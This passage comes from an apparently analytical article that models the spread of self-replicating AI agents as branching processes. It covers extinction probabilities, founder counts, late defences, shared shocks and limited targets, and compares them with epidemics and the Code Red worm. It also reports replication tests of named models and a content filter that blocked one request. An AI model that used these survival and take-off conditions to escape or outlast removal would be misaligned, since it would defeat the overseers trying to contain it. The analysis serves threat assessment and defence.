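Investigators are most likely to study outbreaks that lasted long enough to be noticed. On day ten of the example, the surviving lines are twice as large as the average for all lines. Höhna (2013), in *The time-dependent reconstructed evolutionary process with a key-role for mass-extinction events*, calculates the overall mean by combining surviving and extinct lines. Here 50.2% of lines survive, with an average of 296 copies, and the other 49.8% have none, so the overall mean is 148. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, reverse this calculation by dividing the expected size of an epidemic by its chance of survival, which gives the average size of the epidemics that survive.

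All lines start with one copy, so the surviving lines must have become larger by growing faster early on. The size of this effect follows from the extinction probability x = μ/λ. In a short time h, a founder makes a copy with probability λh, and at least one of the two resulting lines survives with probability 1 − x². Dividing the product of these probabilities by 1 − x, the chance that a founder's line survives for good, gives λh(1 + x). Founders of surviving lines therefore copy themselves at the rate λ(1 + x) = λ + μ. None of these founders can be removed while it is the only copy, since that would end the line.

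In the example, surviving lines first grow at 1.5 per day, three times their long-run rate of 0.5. After one day they average 2.7 copies, compared with 1.6 for all lines. Fitting an exponential curve to that first day would give a doubling time of 17 hours, but the long-run doubling time is 33 hours. Fitting it to the first ten days would still give 29 hours. Czuppon and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, estimates of R from the early data of successful epidemics are too high.

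The overstatement is greatest when λ and μ are nearly equal. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) gives an example from evolution in which a group of species grows to 10,000 over 500 million years, with new species appearing only about 2% faster than old ones die out. Only 2.1% of groups with these rates would survive that long, and those that do start out growing at about 100 times their long-run rate. Palaeontologists call this effect the "push of the past".

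Growth in a surviving outbreak therefore slows after the start even if λ and μ never change. If a defender introduced a countermeasure on the second day, the slowdown could be mistaken for its effect. Comparing the outbreak with others that had no countermeasure would help, provided the comparison included outbreaks that died out.

Records of descent can make a process with removals look like one without them. Suppose investigators seize every running copy on the same day and use the logs to work out which copy made which. Their family tree leaves out every branch that has no running copies. *Phylogenetic dynamics of MRCA ages and empirical moments of a Brownian trait* (2026), a mathematical paper on evolutionary trees, sets out the known result that such a tree follows a pure-birth process. The rate at each moment is λ times the chance that a copy running then still has a running descendant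 on the day of the seizure. A change of time scale turns this into an exact Yule process.

In the example, the tree's branching rate rises from about 0.5 per day early on to one per day just before the seizure, because the newest copies have had almost no time to disappear. The outbreak would therefore seem to be accelerating. The tree would also show no removals, even though copies had been disappearing throughout, so a family tree that looks like a Yule process is no evidence that the spread was unchecked.

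### Two geometric laws

The number of copies that one member makes during its life also has a geometric distribution, which is easy to confuse with the Yule law for population size. For a single copy, the next event is a new copy with probability λ/(λ + μ) and its own removal with probability μ/(λ + μ). It makes exactly k copies if copying comes first k times in a row and removal comes next:

P(K = k) = (μ/(λ + μ)) (λ/(λ + μ))^k for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

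In the example, a copy makes no further copies with probability 1/3, one with probability 2/9 and two with probability 4/27. The mean number is R = 2 and the variance is R(1 + R) = 6.

| | Population size in the Yule process | Copies that one member makes in its life |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest value | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of the smallest value | e^{−λt} | μ/(λ + μ) |
| Mean | e^{λt} | R = λ/μ |
| Changes with time t | Yes | No |
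| Needs removals | No | Yes |

The law for one member's lifetime gives the extinction probability without any reference to time. Czuppon and colleagues explain the reasoning for infections. The line dies out if the founder makes no copies, if it makes one whose line dies out, if it makes two whose lines both die out, and so on. The extinction probability x therefore equals the sum of P(K = k)x^k over all k. For the geometric law this sum is 1/(1 + R − Rx), so

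Rx² − (1 + R)x + 1 = (Rx − 1)(x − 1) = 0.

The solutions are 1/R and 1, and the smaller one is the extinction probability, in agreement with the earlier result.

Using the Yule law in this calculation would wrongly give an extinction probability of zero, because that law assigns zero probability to k = 0. It would also be wrong to use only the chance that a member makes no copies, 1/(1 + R). In the example, this gives 1/3 instead of 1/2 because it leaves out lines that die out after the first member has made copies.

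The formula 1/R also assumes that lifetimes are exponentially distributed. Suppose instead that each copy runs on a rented account that expires after exactly two days, and that it makes one copy a day on average until then. R is still 2, but the number of copies each one makes now has a Poisson distribution, which varies less than the geometric. The equation for x becomes x = e^{−2(1−x)}, and the extinction probability falls from 50% to about 20% because fewer copies disappear very early, when a line is most at risk. *Contact tracing & super-spreaders in the branching-process model*, a study of how tracing affects epidemics, makes the same distinction between fixed and exponential infectious periods. Very unequal copy numbers make extinction more likely for a given R.

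### Failed copying attempts

An attempt to copy can fail, and the effect on the spread depends on how failure affects the agent. Suppose each copy makes attempts at rate a, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If failure is harmless, the agent tries again, and the copying rate is λ = ap. Without removals, a low success rate only slows the process. An agent that succeeds one time in three spreads a third as fast as one that always succeeds.

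If copies also disappear for unrelated reasons, failed attempts make the line more likely to die out. They do no direct damage, but they use up part of each copy's limited lifetime. For example, an agent might make three attempts a day, with copies removed at a rate of μ = 0.5 per day. If every attempt succeeded, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, would be 6, and the line would die out with probability 1/6. With one success in three, R is 2 and the probability is 1/2.

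A failed attempt can also be dangerous in itself, for example if it sets off an alarm that leads defenders back to the attacker. Let d be the probability that a failure leads to the removal of the copy that made the attempt, and suppose that copies disappear in no other way. The copying rate is then ap and the removal rate is a(1 − p)d. The attempt rate a cancels out of their ratio, so the extinction probability is

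d(1 − p)/p, or one if this is greater than one.

A faster agent therefore has the same chance of survival as a slower one. Its line just takes off or dies out sooner.

In the tests by Air and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 succeeded 12 times out of 36 (p = 1/3) and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 29 times out of 36.

| Chance d that a failure is fatal | Extinction probability at p = 1/3 | Extinction probability at p = 29/36 |
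|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Certain | 12% |
| 1 | Certain | 24% |

The bottom row is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. It would require every failed attempt to end in the attacker's removal. The test servers had no defensive layers, so the experiments provide no estimate of d.

With d = 1, each attempt either adds one copy or removes one. The line then closely resembles a gambler who starts with one coin and stakes one coin on each round, which is the problem of gambler's ruin. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, a paper on the fossil record, compares the survival of a group of species to the same problem. If the gambler wins no more than half of the rounds, ruin is eventually certain. Raising the success rate from a third to a half therefore leaves extinction certain, while raising it from a half to 29/36 cuts the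 probability of extinction from 100% to 24%.

For other values of d, extinction is certain unless p is greater than d/(1 + d). Crawley and Tanaka's threshold for growth in the average population gives the same condition when applied to fatal failures. Above this threshold, the average population grows, but an individual line can still die out.

### Several founders and the point of take-off

If k founders start independent lines, the spread fails only if all of the lines die out. *Convergence Rates for the Degree Distribution in a Dynamic Network Model* (2015), a paper on random networks, gives the probability that this happens by time t as P_0(t)^k, where P_0(t) is the probability that a single line has died out by then. When the copying rate λ is greater than the removal rate μ, this probability approaches (μ/λ)^k as t grows.

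With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, two founders reduce the extinction probability from 50% to 25%, and ten reduce it to about 0.1%. The number of founders matters most for an agent that can barely sustain itself. At R = 1.1, the extinction probability is 91% if the agent escapes as one instance, 39% if it escapes as ten, and under 1% if it escapes as fifty. If R is one or less, extinction is eventually certain however many founders there are. These figures assume that the lines fail independently, which would not be true of fifty instances on the same stolen account.

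The formula also applies to a population that has grown to k copies from one founder, because the copies' future does not depend on how they arose. It can therefore be used to define take-off as the point at which the remaining extinction risk becomes negligible. If a 1% risk counts as negligible, take-off happens at seven copies when R = 2 and at 49 copies when R = 1.1.

It also gives the chance that a line never reaches a chosen size m. Write x for μ/λ and ρ for the chance of reaching m. A line that dies out either never reaches m, or reaches it and then dies out from there, so x = (1 − ρ) + ρx^m. Solving for ρ gives

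ρ = (1 − x)/(1 − x^m).

In the example, a line fails to reach two copies with probability 33%, three copies with probability 43%, and ten copies with probability 49.95%. The last figure is close to the extinction probability of 50% because lines that reach ten copies rarely die out.

Chance extinction happens while the population is small, so a limited supply of machines hardly affects it. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009), a survey of the mathematics of epidemics, shows that an epidemic among n people behaves like a process with unlimited targets while the number of contacts is small compared with √n. If copies chose their targets at random from a million suitable machines, they would seldom try the same one twice in their first hundred attempts. At R = 2, nearly every line that would die out by chance would have done so by then.

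## When the copying rate is not constant or not the same for every copy

In the Yule process and the linear birth–death process, every copy has the same constant copying rate. Real rates would vary over time and between copies. Copying would slow as administrators fixed the flaw the agent relies on, and a new copy might need a day of downloading before it could do anything. Some copies would land on fast servers with many stored passwords, others on machines that give no access to further machines. Such variation can change the distribution of population sizes, the chance that the spread starts, or both.

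### Rates that change over time

Suppose that all copies still share one rate, λ(t), but that it changes over time. Cutting the time up to t into ever thinner slices, as for a constant rate, gives

P(no copy by time t) = e^{−Λ(t)},

where Λ(t) is the integral of λ from 0 to t. This accumulated rate is also the average number of copies that the founder itself makes by time t.

The population size keeps its geometric distribution. Imagine a clock that shows Λ(t) instead of t, so that it runs fast when the copying rate is high and slowly when it is low. By this clock, every copy makes new ones at a constant rate of one, which is a Yule process. Hence

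P(N = n) = e^{−Λ(t)}(1 − e^{−Λ(t)})^{n−1} for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Höhna quotes formulas from Kendall's solution for changing rates, which reduce to this law when μ = 0. The mean is e^{Λ(t)}, so the chance that the founder is still alone is one divided by the mean, as with a constant rate. If copies are made at a rate of three per day per agent, but only during eight unwatched hours each night, the population has the same size distribution at the end of each full day as it would with steady copying at one per day.

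The founder is certain to copy itself eventually only if the accumulated rate Λ(t) grows without limit. If Λ(t) levels off at a finite value Λ(∞), the probability that the founder never makes a copy is e^{−Λ(∞)}. *The Augmented Jump Chain* (2020), a paper on simulating random processes, derives the same waiting-time formula in an appendix but treats the event as certain to happen eventually.

In a simple case, the rate decays exponentially, λ(t) = λ₀e^{−δt}. This could happen if administrators patched a constant share of the remaining vulnerable machines each day while the copies searched for targets at random. The accumulated rate levels off at λ₀/δ. In the table, λ₀ is one copy per agent per day.

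| λ₀/δ | Time in which the rate halves | Chance that the founder never makes a copy | Mean final size | Median final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 hours | 61% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 17 hours | 37% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 33 hours | 14% | 7.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.5 days | 0.7% | 148 | 103 |

In all of these cases, the population stops growing without losing any copies. In the second row, more than a third of founders run alone for ever. Without removals, such a halt in growth is the only way a founder that can copy itself can have a nonzero chance of never doing so.

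The spread can be certain to start even if the copying rate falls towards zero. If λ(t) = 1/(1 + t) per day, for example, the integral of the rate is ln(1 + t), which grows without limit. The chance that the founder is still alone after t days is 1/(1 + t), which is 9% after ten days and 1% after a hundred. This chance tends to zero, so the spread is certain to start, although the mean population grows only linearly.

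### Defences that arrive late

Removal rates can change over time too. Kendall's solution gives the chance that a line is still alive at time t, and it takes a simple form if M(s) stands for the mean population at time s:

P(alive at time t) = 1/(1 + ∫₀ᵗ μ(s)/M(s) ds).

The removal rate at each moment is divided by the mean population at that moment, so removals do most to end a line while it is small. Take the earlier example with λ = 1 and μ = 0.5 per day, in which half of all lines die out. If removals begin only after three days, 4.7% of lines die out. If they begin at once but stop after three days, 44% die out, nearly as many as with permanent removals. If they begin on day ten, the median time that Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intrusion, one line in 22,000 dies out.

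Late removals can still end a spread if they keep intensifying. One of Kendall's two examples, which Niels Arley used to model showers of cosmic-ray particles, has a constant birth rate and a death rate that rises in proportion to time. Suppose that copies replicate once a day and that defenders raise the removal rate from zero by 0.1 per day every day. The mean population rises to 148 on day ten, when the two rates are equal, and falls back to one on day twenty. On day ten, 86% of lines are still alive. By day 25, fewer than one in 500 is left, and every line eventually dies out. Most of these lines would have started successfully and grown past the size at which extinction by chance is a serious risk under constant rates.

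Kendall also showed that the birth and death rates can be chosen to make the mean population size follow any desired curve, usually in many different ways. A record of average population sizes is therefore not enough to determine whether growth slowed because copies made fewer new ones or because more of them disappeared.

### Copies that divide a fixed budget

The rate can also depend on how many generations separate a copy from the founder. Dascaliuc and colleagues study a version of the Yule process in which each new generation copies at half the rate of the one before. Two new members replace each one that reproduces, so an AI agent and its new copy would each continue at half the agent's previous rate. This might happen if they split a fixed amount of rented computing power.

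The total copying rate then never changes, because each copying event replaces one copy with two that each have half its rate. New copies keep arriving at the founder's original rate λ, so the number made by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean λt. At λ = 0.693 per day, the mean population after ten days is 7.9, compared with 1,024 in a Yule process. The chance that the founder is still the only copy after ten days is 1 in 1,024 in both cases, because the two processes are identical until the first new copy appears.

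The worm that Guan and colleagues tested also spread at a roughly constant pace at first and then slowed. Its replicas shared a pool of graphics processors, which could in principle produce linear growth, but so could a network of only 33 machines.

### Set-up time before copying

Kendall (1948), in *On the Role of Variable Generation Time*, called it unrealistic to assume that an individual's chance of reproducing does not depend on its age. Under that assumption the wait to reproduce is exponential, so very short gaps between generations are the most likely, which is unrealistic for both dividing cells and AI agents. Kendall instead split the wait into k stages, each with its own exponential duration. An agent's stages might be finding a server, breaking in, transferring the weights and starting the program. With one stage, this is the Yule process. As k grows and the mean wait stays the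 same, the waits become more equal, and in the limit the population doubles at regular intervals.

Richard Bellman and Theodore Harris developed the general theory, which allows any distribution for the wait T. If both parent and copy begin a new wait after each copying, the long-run growth rate r solves

2 × (the average of e^{−rT}) = 1.

The growth rate r is the value at which the average of e^{−rT} equals 1/2, where T is the time an agent takes to make a copy. If these times are exponential with a mean of one day, the average is 1/(1 + r), so r = 1 per day. If every copy takes exactly one day, the average is e^{−r}, so r = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per day. Starting from one agent, the mean population after ten days is 22,026 in the first case and 1,024 in the second, although copying takes one day on average in both. Using a measured average copying time in the Yule formula therefore overestimates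 growth if the real times are fairly regular.

Regular waits also make the spread unlikely to start very early or very late, though it is still certain to start. Suppose the wait averages one day and has ten equal stages. The chance that the founder is still alone after half a day is 97%, compared with 61% for an exponential wait. After two days, it is 0.5%, compared with 14%.

The size of the whole population also becomes easier to predict. Kendall suggested that its standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, is about the same as that of the wait. For ten stages this gives 32%, and an exact calculation for the long run gives 31%, compared with 100% in a Yule process.

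In other cases, a copy may need set-up time only once, after which it copies at a constant rate. The same would apply to a copy that must first earn a fixed budget, if the earning always takes equally long. Let the set-up take a days. Because nothing disappears, the copies that are ready at time t are those that already existed at time t − a. The mean population M(t) therefore satisfies

dM/dt = λM(t − a).

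If the mean population grows exponentially, as M(t) = Ce^{rt}, then r = λe^{−ra}, where λ is the copying rate and a is the set-up time each new copy needs before it can replicate. With λ = 1 per day and one day of set-up, r = e^{−r}, so r is about 0.57 per day and the doubling time is 29 hours, compared with 17 hours without set-up. If the founder is ready from the start, the mean population after ten days is 327, compared with 22,026 without set-up.

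If the founder can copy from the start, the chance that it is still alone at a given time is unchanged. If it needs the same one-day set-up as its copies, the spread starts exactly one day later. In both cases, the number of copies no longer has a geometric distribution. For the first day after the founder is ready, only it can copy, so the number of new copies has a Poisson distribution. In the long run, the standard deviation of the number of copies is 63% of the mean, again less than in a Yule process.

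A copy's rate may also fall with age, perhaps because it tries the easiest targets nearby and then runs out. This differs from a decline that affects all copies at once, because each new copy starts at the full rate. Suppose a copy of age s replicates at the rate λ₀e^{−δs}, with λ₀/δ = 2. The founder has a 14% chance of never making a copy, as in the earlier table. Every later copy has the same chance of making none, and the probability that the line eventually stops growing is 20%. Otherwise it grows without limit, at a long-run rate of λ₀ − δ. If λ₀/δ is one or less, every line eventually stops growing, with all its copies still running but no longer able to spread.

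### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far treat λ as known. Before any outbreak, an analyst would have to estimate it, and the uncertainty makes a late start much more likely than a calculation using only the best estimate would show. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.3 per day. At the average rate of 0.7, the chance of no copy in ten days would be 0.09%. But the chance is 37% at 0.1 per day and practically zero at 1.3, so the overall chance is about 18%. Uncertainty about λ always raises this chance to some degree because e^{−λt} is a convex function of λ, so its average over several rates is higher than its value at the average rate.

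For a smoother example, let the analyst's uncertainty about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean m. (Statisticians call such a distribution, set before any data come in, a prior.) One rate applies to all copies, but the analyst does not know which. Averaging e^{−λt} over the prior gives

P(no copy by time t) = 1/(1 + mt).

The table compares this with the earlier example of a population that doubles daily on average.

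| After ten days | λ known to be 0.693 per day | λ uncertain, with mean 0.693 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Founder still alone | 0.1% | 12.6% |
| Median number of copies | 710 | about 76 |
| 1,000 copies or more | 38% | 35% |
| More than a million copies | practically zero | 13% |
| Mean number of copies | 1,024 | infinite |

The last column comes from the Yule distribution, which Yule derived for genera of mixed ages. The same distribution arises here because the geometric law depends on the rate and the time only through their product λt, so exponentially distributed rates have the same effect as exponentially distributed ages.

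The mean is infinite from day 1.44 onwards because e^{λt} then grows with λ faster than the probability of high rates shrinks. Excluding extreme rates makes the mean finite but hardly more useful. After ten days, it is 4.8 million if the analyst excludes rates above two per day, and 24 billion if the limit is three per day. These two forecasts agree closely about everything likely to happen, and their means differ because of rates that have a probability of less than 6% under the original prior. A median and a few probabilities describe such a forecast better than a mean.

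Uncertainty also makes the waiting time informative. Suppose the analyst knows that the founder is still running and has made no copy in ten days. The updated distribution for λ is again exponential, with mean

m/(1 + mt) = 0.693/7.93 = 0.087 per day.

Ten days without a copy reduce the estimated rate to an eighth of its former value. The chance of a first copy on the eleventh day is then 8%, compared with 50% if λ were known to be 0.693, and the chance of one in the next ten days is 47% instead of 99.9%. But for an agent with a long set-up, a quiet period can mean that the set-up is almost finished and a copy is becoming more likely.

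Extra founders do less to raise the chance of an early copy when they all share the same unknown rate. With the uncertain rate, the chance that ten founders make no copy in a day is 12.6% instead of about 0.1% (1 in 1,024), because if the agent copies slowly, all ten founders do.

### Rates that differ between copies

Copies may each have their own copying rate instead of sharing one unknown rate. The result then depends on whether a new copy inherits its parent's rate or gets a fresh one.

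A fresh rate for each copy is plausible when speed depends mainly on the machine. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, for example, only five of the 33 hosts counted as having graphics processors. Suppose that each copy's rate is drawn independently from the same exponential distribution with mean 0.693 per day. The probability that the founder is still alone after ten days is 12.6%, as before. But the mean population is exactly 1,024, the same as in the Yule process, because each new copy's expected rate is 0.693 per day, however fast its parent copied. This population therefore has the same mean as the Yule process at every moment, but is over a hundred times as likely not to have started growing by day ten.

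Copies may plausibly inherit their parent's copying rate when that rate depends on the model, its instructions or its tools. Faster lines then make up a growing share of the population. If one founder's line copies at 0.5 per day and another's at one per day, their mean sizes after ten days are 148 and 22,026. The faster line then makes up more than 99% of the expected total, and the average rate has risen from 0.75 to almost one per day, though no individual copy has become faster.

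Crawley and Tanaka avoid this problem by assuming that the mix of configurations (each unit's model, tools and budget) stays the same as the population grows, so one average represents it at every size. This assumption fits if a copy's rate depends on the machine it runs on. It would understate growth if copies kept their parents' configuration and some configurations copied faster.

Whether new differences arise between copies depends on how the agent copies itself. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that copying a file of weights produces no variation, so a population of exact copies cannot evolve. In his experiments, a tiny language model instead writes out a text, the "genome", which is both a program that trains the next model and the text that model learns to write. Errors in the writing act as mutations. In one line, a harmless change in a comment passed to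 all 20 children and all 20 sampled grandchildren. An agent that copies its weights exactly could still pass on changes to its instructions or tools, and these could affect how fast it copies itself.

### Founders that cannot or will not copy

Some founders may have a copying rate of zero. Strictly, such a founder is not a working copy, but someone who discovers an escaped agent may not know that. If c is the probability that the founder is incapable and all other founders copy at the rate λ, then

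P(no copy by time t) = c + (1 − c)e^{−λt}.

The second term shrinks to zero over time, so the chance of no start approaches c. With c = 20% and λ = 0.693 per day, the mean population after ten days is still 819, but one founder in five never spreads. The population sizes for the other four follow the usual geometric distribution.

The longer the founder goes without making a copy, the more likely it is to be incapable of copying itself. After one day without a copy, the probability that it is incapable rises from 20% to 33%. After three days it is 67%, and after ten it is 99.6%. Someone who finds an agent that has made no copies in ten days could be fairly confident that it never will, provided that λ would be 0.693 for a capable one. If the rate is also uncertain, a slow founder is much harder to distinguish from an incapable one.

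Hintze's study shows how incapacity can arise. He asked language models to write a genome that would train a small self-copying model. Five of nine leading models wrote one whose offspring could also replicate, but none of the eighteen smaller models he ran locally did. Grok 4.7 produced only plans and no code. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model, working as Hintze's coding agent, had written all the genomes for the study. Refusal can therefore depend on how someone accesses a model as well as on which model it is.

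Occasional refusals lower λ, just as harmless failed attempts do. Only a refusal or failure that persists through every attempt adds to c.

Copies that can't copy themselves also hinder the spread less than a founder that can't. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations of his simplest line, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies of their parent. All the others had lost the ability to reproduce. In one, an error had changed the name of the output file, so the trained model was saved where the test environment did not look for it. Overall, 72% of the offspring could reproduce.

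If AI copies failed in the same way, and each failure were independent, an agent that installed one copy per day would make working copies at a rate of 0.72 per day. The working copies would still follow a Yule process, with a mean of about 1,300 after ten days instead of 22,026, and the chance that the spread never starts would still be zero. The worm of Guan and colleagues completed its installation step on 88% of the hosts it had broken into, and in a model without removals, failures on the other 12% would also only slow the growth.

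### Very unequal numbers of copies

Once copies can disappear, it matters how evenly replication is distributed among them. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, 2005) models this for infections. Each infected person has their own expected number of further cases, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution around that expectation. The number of cases per person then has a negative binomial distribution, whose parameter k measures how evenly cases are distributed among individuals. When k is very large, everyone has nearly the same expectation and the numbers are close to Poisson. When k = 1 they are geometric, as in the linear birth–death process. When k is small, a few individuals cause most of the cases. The paper estimates k at about 0.16 for SARS in Singapore in 2003.

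Applied to copies of an agent, the distribution gives the share that make no copies as (1 + R/k)^{−k}. The extinction probability x is the smallest solution of

x = (1 + R(1 − x)/k)^{−k}.

For k = 1, this equation is the same as the one for the linear birth–death process. The table uses R = 1.5 throughout and defines take-off as the point at which the remaining risk of extinction is at most 1%.

| Numbers of copies | Share that make none | Variance | Chance that the line dies out | Size at take-off |
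|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 1.5 | 42% | 6 |
| Geometric (k = 1) | 40% | 3.75 | 67% | 12 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 76% | 24 | 93% | 66 |

In every row, a copy makes 1.5 new copies on average. But in the last row the founder has a 76% chance of making none, and a founder that does succeed often leaves copies that fail too. The reason is again convexity. If each offspring's line has a chance x below one of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is x raised to the number of offspring. Going from two offspring to none raises that chance by more than going from two to four lowers it.

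When fewer lines survive, the survivors are larger on average. In the long run, the average surviving line is about 1.7 times as large as the average for all lines if the numbers are Poisson, three times if they are geometric, and about fifteen times if k = 0.1. An agent whose success depended on a few lucky finds, such as a data centre with many idle processors, would usually fail to spread but occasionally spread very fast.

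No one has estimated k for self-copying agents. The closest evidence comes from the spread of malicious content in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the most active fifth of agents caused 62% of the infections and 43% of agents caused none. In a geometric distribution with the same share of zeros, the most active fifth would cause 63%. Two percentages cannot establish the shape of a distribution, but these suggest a k close to one, as in the linear birth–death process, rather than the extreme inequality in the table's last row.

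## When copies do not succeed and fail independently

So far, copies have succeeded or failed independently, except where they all had the same unknown rate. Copies of an AI agent would often not be independent. They run the same weights, so a server configuration that stops one will probably stop the others. They use the same tools, so one software update can make a tool useless to all of them. They may also run on the same kind of host, perhaps on accounts with one cloud provider, which could close them all at once.

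Copies can also affect each other directly, by competing for machines or working together. Each copy's replication rate then depends on how many copies there are.

### Shared flaws

Suppose ten founders each have a 1/2 chance of failing to spread. If they are independent, all ten fail with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. If they all depend on one tool that either works or doesn't, all ten fail with probability 1/2. Five founders succeed on average either way, but with the shared tool the number is always ten or zero.

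Real founders would probably share some causes of failure but not others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fatal flaw affects all ten, such as an installation script that doesn't work on current servers. If there is no such flaw, each founder fails independently with probability 37.5%. Each founder's overall chance of failure is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 1/2, and the correlation between two founders' outcomes is only 0.25. But the chance that all ten fail is now 20%, about 200 times what it would be if they failed independently. Starting with a thousand founders would leave that chance at about 20%, because the flaw would affect all of them.

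Shared flaws also limit what a tester can learn from repeated runs. In this example, three failures in a row raise the probability of a common flaw from 20% to 83%. Ten failed copies on one test network are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent failures, because correcting one script could give every copy a good chance of success.

The first version of the computer worm Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, had a flaw of this kind. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes how each infected server generated random internet addresses and tried to break into the machines there. The random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy worked through the same lists of addresses in the same order, and a new copy began with addresses that older copies had already tried. The worm spread only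 linearly and never reached many machines. A second version, almost identical but without this error, appeared on 19 July and infected nearly all the vulnerable servers on the internet.

Staniford and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.8 new machines per hour for the corrected version. At that rate, a Yule process has a mean of about 8,100 copies after five hours. If only the founder can find new machines, because every other copy is behind it on the same list, the mean is 10. The chance that the founder is still alone is 0.01% in both cases, because they are identical until the founder makes its first copy.

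Language models normally generate output with some randomness, so copies of an AI agent would not all take exactly the same steps. But because the copies have identical weights and instructions, many of them could still end up at the same few targets.

### Shared shocks

A shared shock removes or disables many copies at once. We can see how much this matters by comparing two cases in which each copy replicates at a rate of λ = 0.693 per day and is removed at a rate of 0.1 per day. In the first, copies are removed independently, as in the linear birth–death process. In the second, a single event, such as a provider's ban on all their accounts, occurs at a rate of 0.1 per day and removes every copy.

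| Day | Mean number of copies, either way | Chance of extinction with separate removals | Chance of extinction with one event for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 19 | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 377 | 14% | 63% |
| 30 | 53 million | 14% | 95% |

If copies are removed separately, a lineage of a few dozen is nearly safe from extinction, but a ban covering all the accounts ends a population of a million as easily as a single copy. With the risk of such a ban, extinction is certain in the long run, extra founders on the same provider don't reduce the risk, and no population is large enough to count as having taken off. The average population size is the same in both cases only because the few populations that avoid a ban for 30 days have a mean of about a billion copies, assuming machines never run short.

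Most shocks would spare some copies. At one doubling a day, an event that removes 99% of a large population sets its growth back by 6.6 days. The same event would have a 72% chance of wiping out a population of 32 copies. A patch or an account ban is therefore much more likely to end the spread in the first week than in the third.

Repeated shocks can end even a large population if they are severe enough. Suppose they occur at rate ν and each copy survives a given shock with probability s. Growth adds λ per day to the logarithm of the population, and each shock adds ln s, which is negative. The line can survive in the long run only if

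λ + ν ln s > 0, or s > e^{−λ/ν}.

With λ = 0.693 and a shock every ten days on average, the critical value of s is 1/1,024, so defenders would have to remove more than 99.9% of the copies in each shock to make extinction certain.

Code Red also shows how a few unusual hosts can keep a population going when the other copies stop spreading. Every copy was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July. Staniford and colleagues report that machines with inaccurate clocks kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its program allowed it to spread again. Each infected server then found about 0.7 others per hour, down from 1.8. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime.

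### Good and bad generations

Shared conditions can also make copying easier or harder for a while. A newly published software flaw might help every copy for a week, and a security campaign might then hinder them all. *On Branching Processes in Random Environments* (Smith and Wilkinson, 1969) models populations of this kind. The conditions are chosen at random for each generation and apply to every member. Let m be the mean number of members that each one leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it is still running. In this model, m varies randomly from one generation to the next.

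Smith and Wilkinson proved that extinction is certain if the average of ln m is zero or less. If the average is positive, the line has some chance of surviving forever, as long as a technical condition rules out generations that are too likely to be fatal. Athreya and Karlin (1971) developed the theory further in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*. Keiding (1974) notes in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments* that Lewontin and Cohen had given an equivalent condition for extinction.

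The logarithm matters because the expected size after many generations, for a given sequence of conditions, is the product of the values of m. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the values of ln m. Over a long period, good and bad generations occur in nearly their expected proportions, so the average of ln m determines whether the product grows or shrinks.

Suppose m is 3 in a good generation and 0.2 in a bad one, each with probability 1/2. The average of m is 1.6, so the mean population after ten generations is 110 copies per founder. But one good generation and one bad one together multiply the population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The line is certain to die out because the average of ln m is negative, at −0.26.

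The mean keeps growing because of very rare histories. The chance that all ten generations are good is only 1 in 1,024, but the mean size in that case is 59,049, so it contributes more than half of the overall mean of 110. After a hundred generations the mean is above 10^20, but over 97% of histories have too few good generations for the expected size to exceed one copy.

If each copy had its own good or bad conditions, m would still average 1.6, but good and bad luck would partly cancel out within each generation. With Poisson numbers of offspring, the line would die out with probability 63%. When the copies share conditions, that probability rises to 100%, although average growth is the same.

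If m is 0.5 instead of 0.2 in bad generations, the average of ln m becomes positive, at 0.20, so the line can survive. But extra founders help much less than they would if their lines were independent. According to *The asymptotic behaviour of extinction probability in the Smith–Wilkinson branching process* (2016), the extinction probability for k founders falls only about as fast as k^{−θ} if some conditions bring m below one. Here θ is about 0.52, so cutting the probability to a tenth takes about eighty times as many founders. If each founder's line died out independently with probability 1/2, three or four extra founders would be enough.

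### A limited number of targets

Copies that never interfere with each other otherwise may still compete for machines. Let K be the number of suitable machines, including those already in use, and suppose that each copy tries machines at random. When n machines are occupied, a share 1 − n/K is free, so only that share of attempts can succeed. Each copy therefore makes new ones at the rate λ(1 − n/K), and the whole population grows at the rate

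λn(1 − n/K).

Ecologists call this logistic growth and call K the carrying capacity.

The limit hardly affects the founder, whose copying rate falls only from λ to λ(1 − 1/K). With K = 1,000 machines and λ = 0.693 per day, the chance that the founder is still alone after ten days is 0.098%, the same as in the Yule process to three decimal places. If no copies are removed, the spread is still certain to start eventually.

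Later growth changes completely. If chance is ignored, the population follows n(t) = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^{−λt}).

| Day | Unlimited machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

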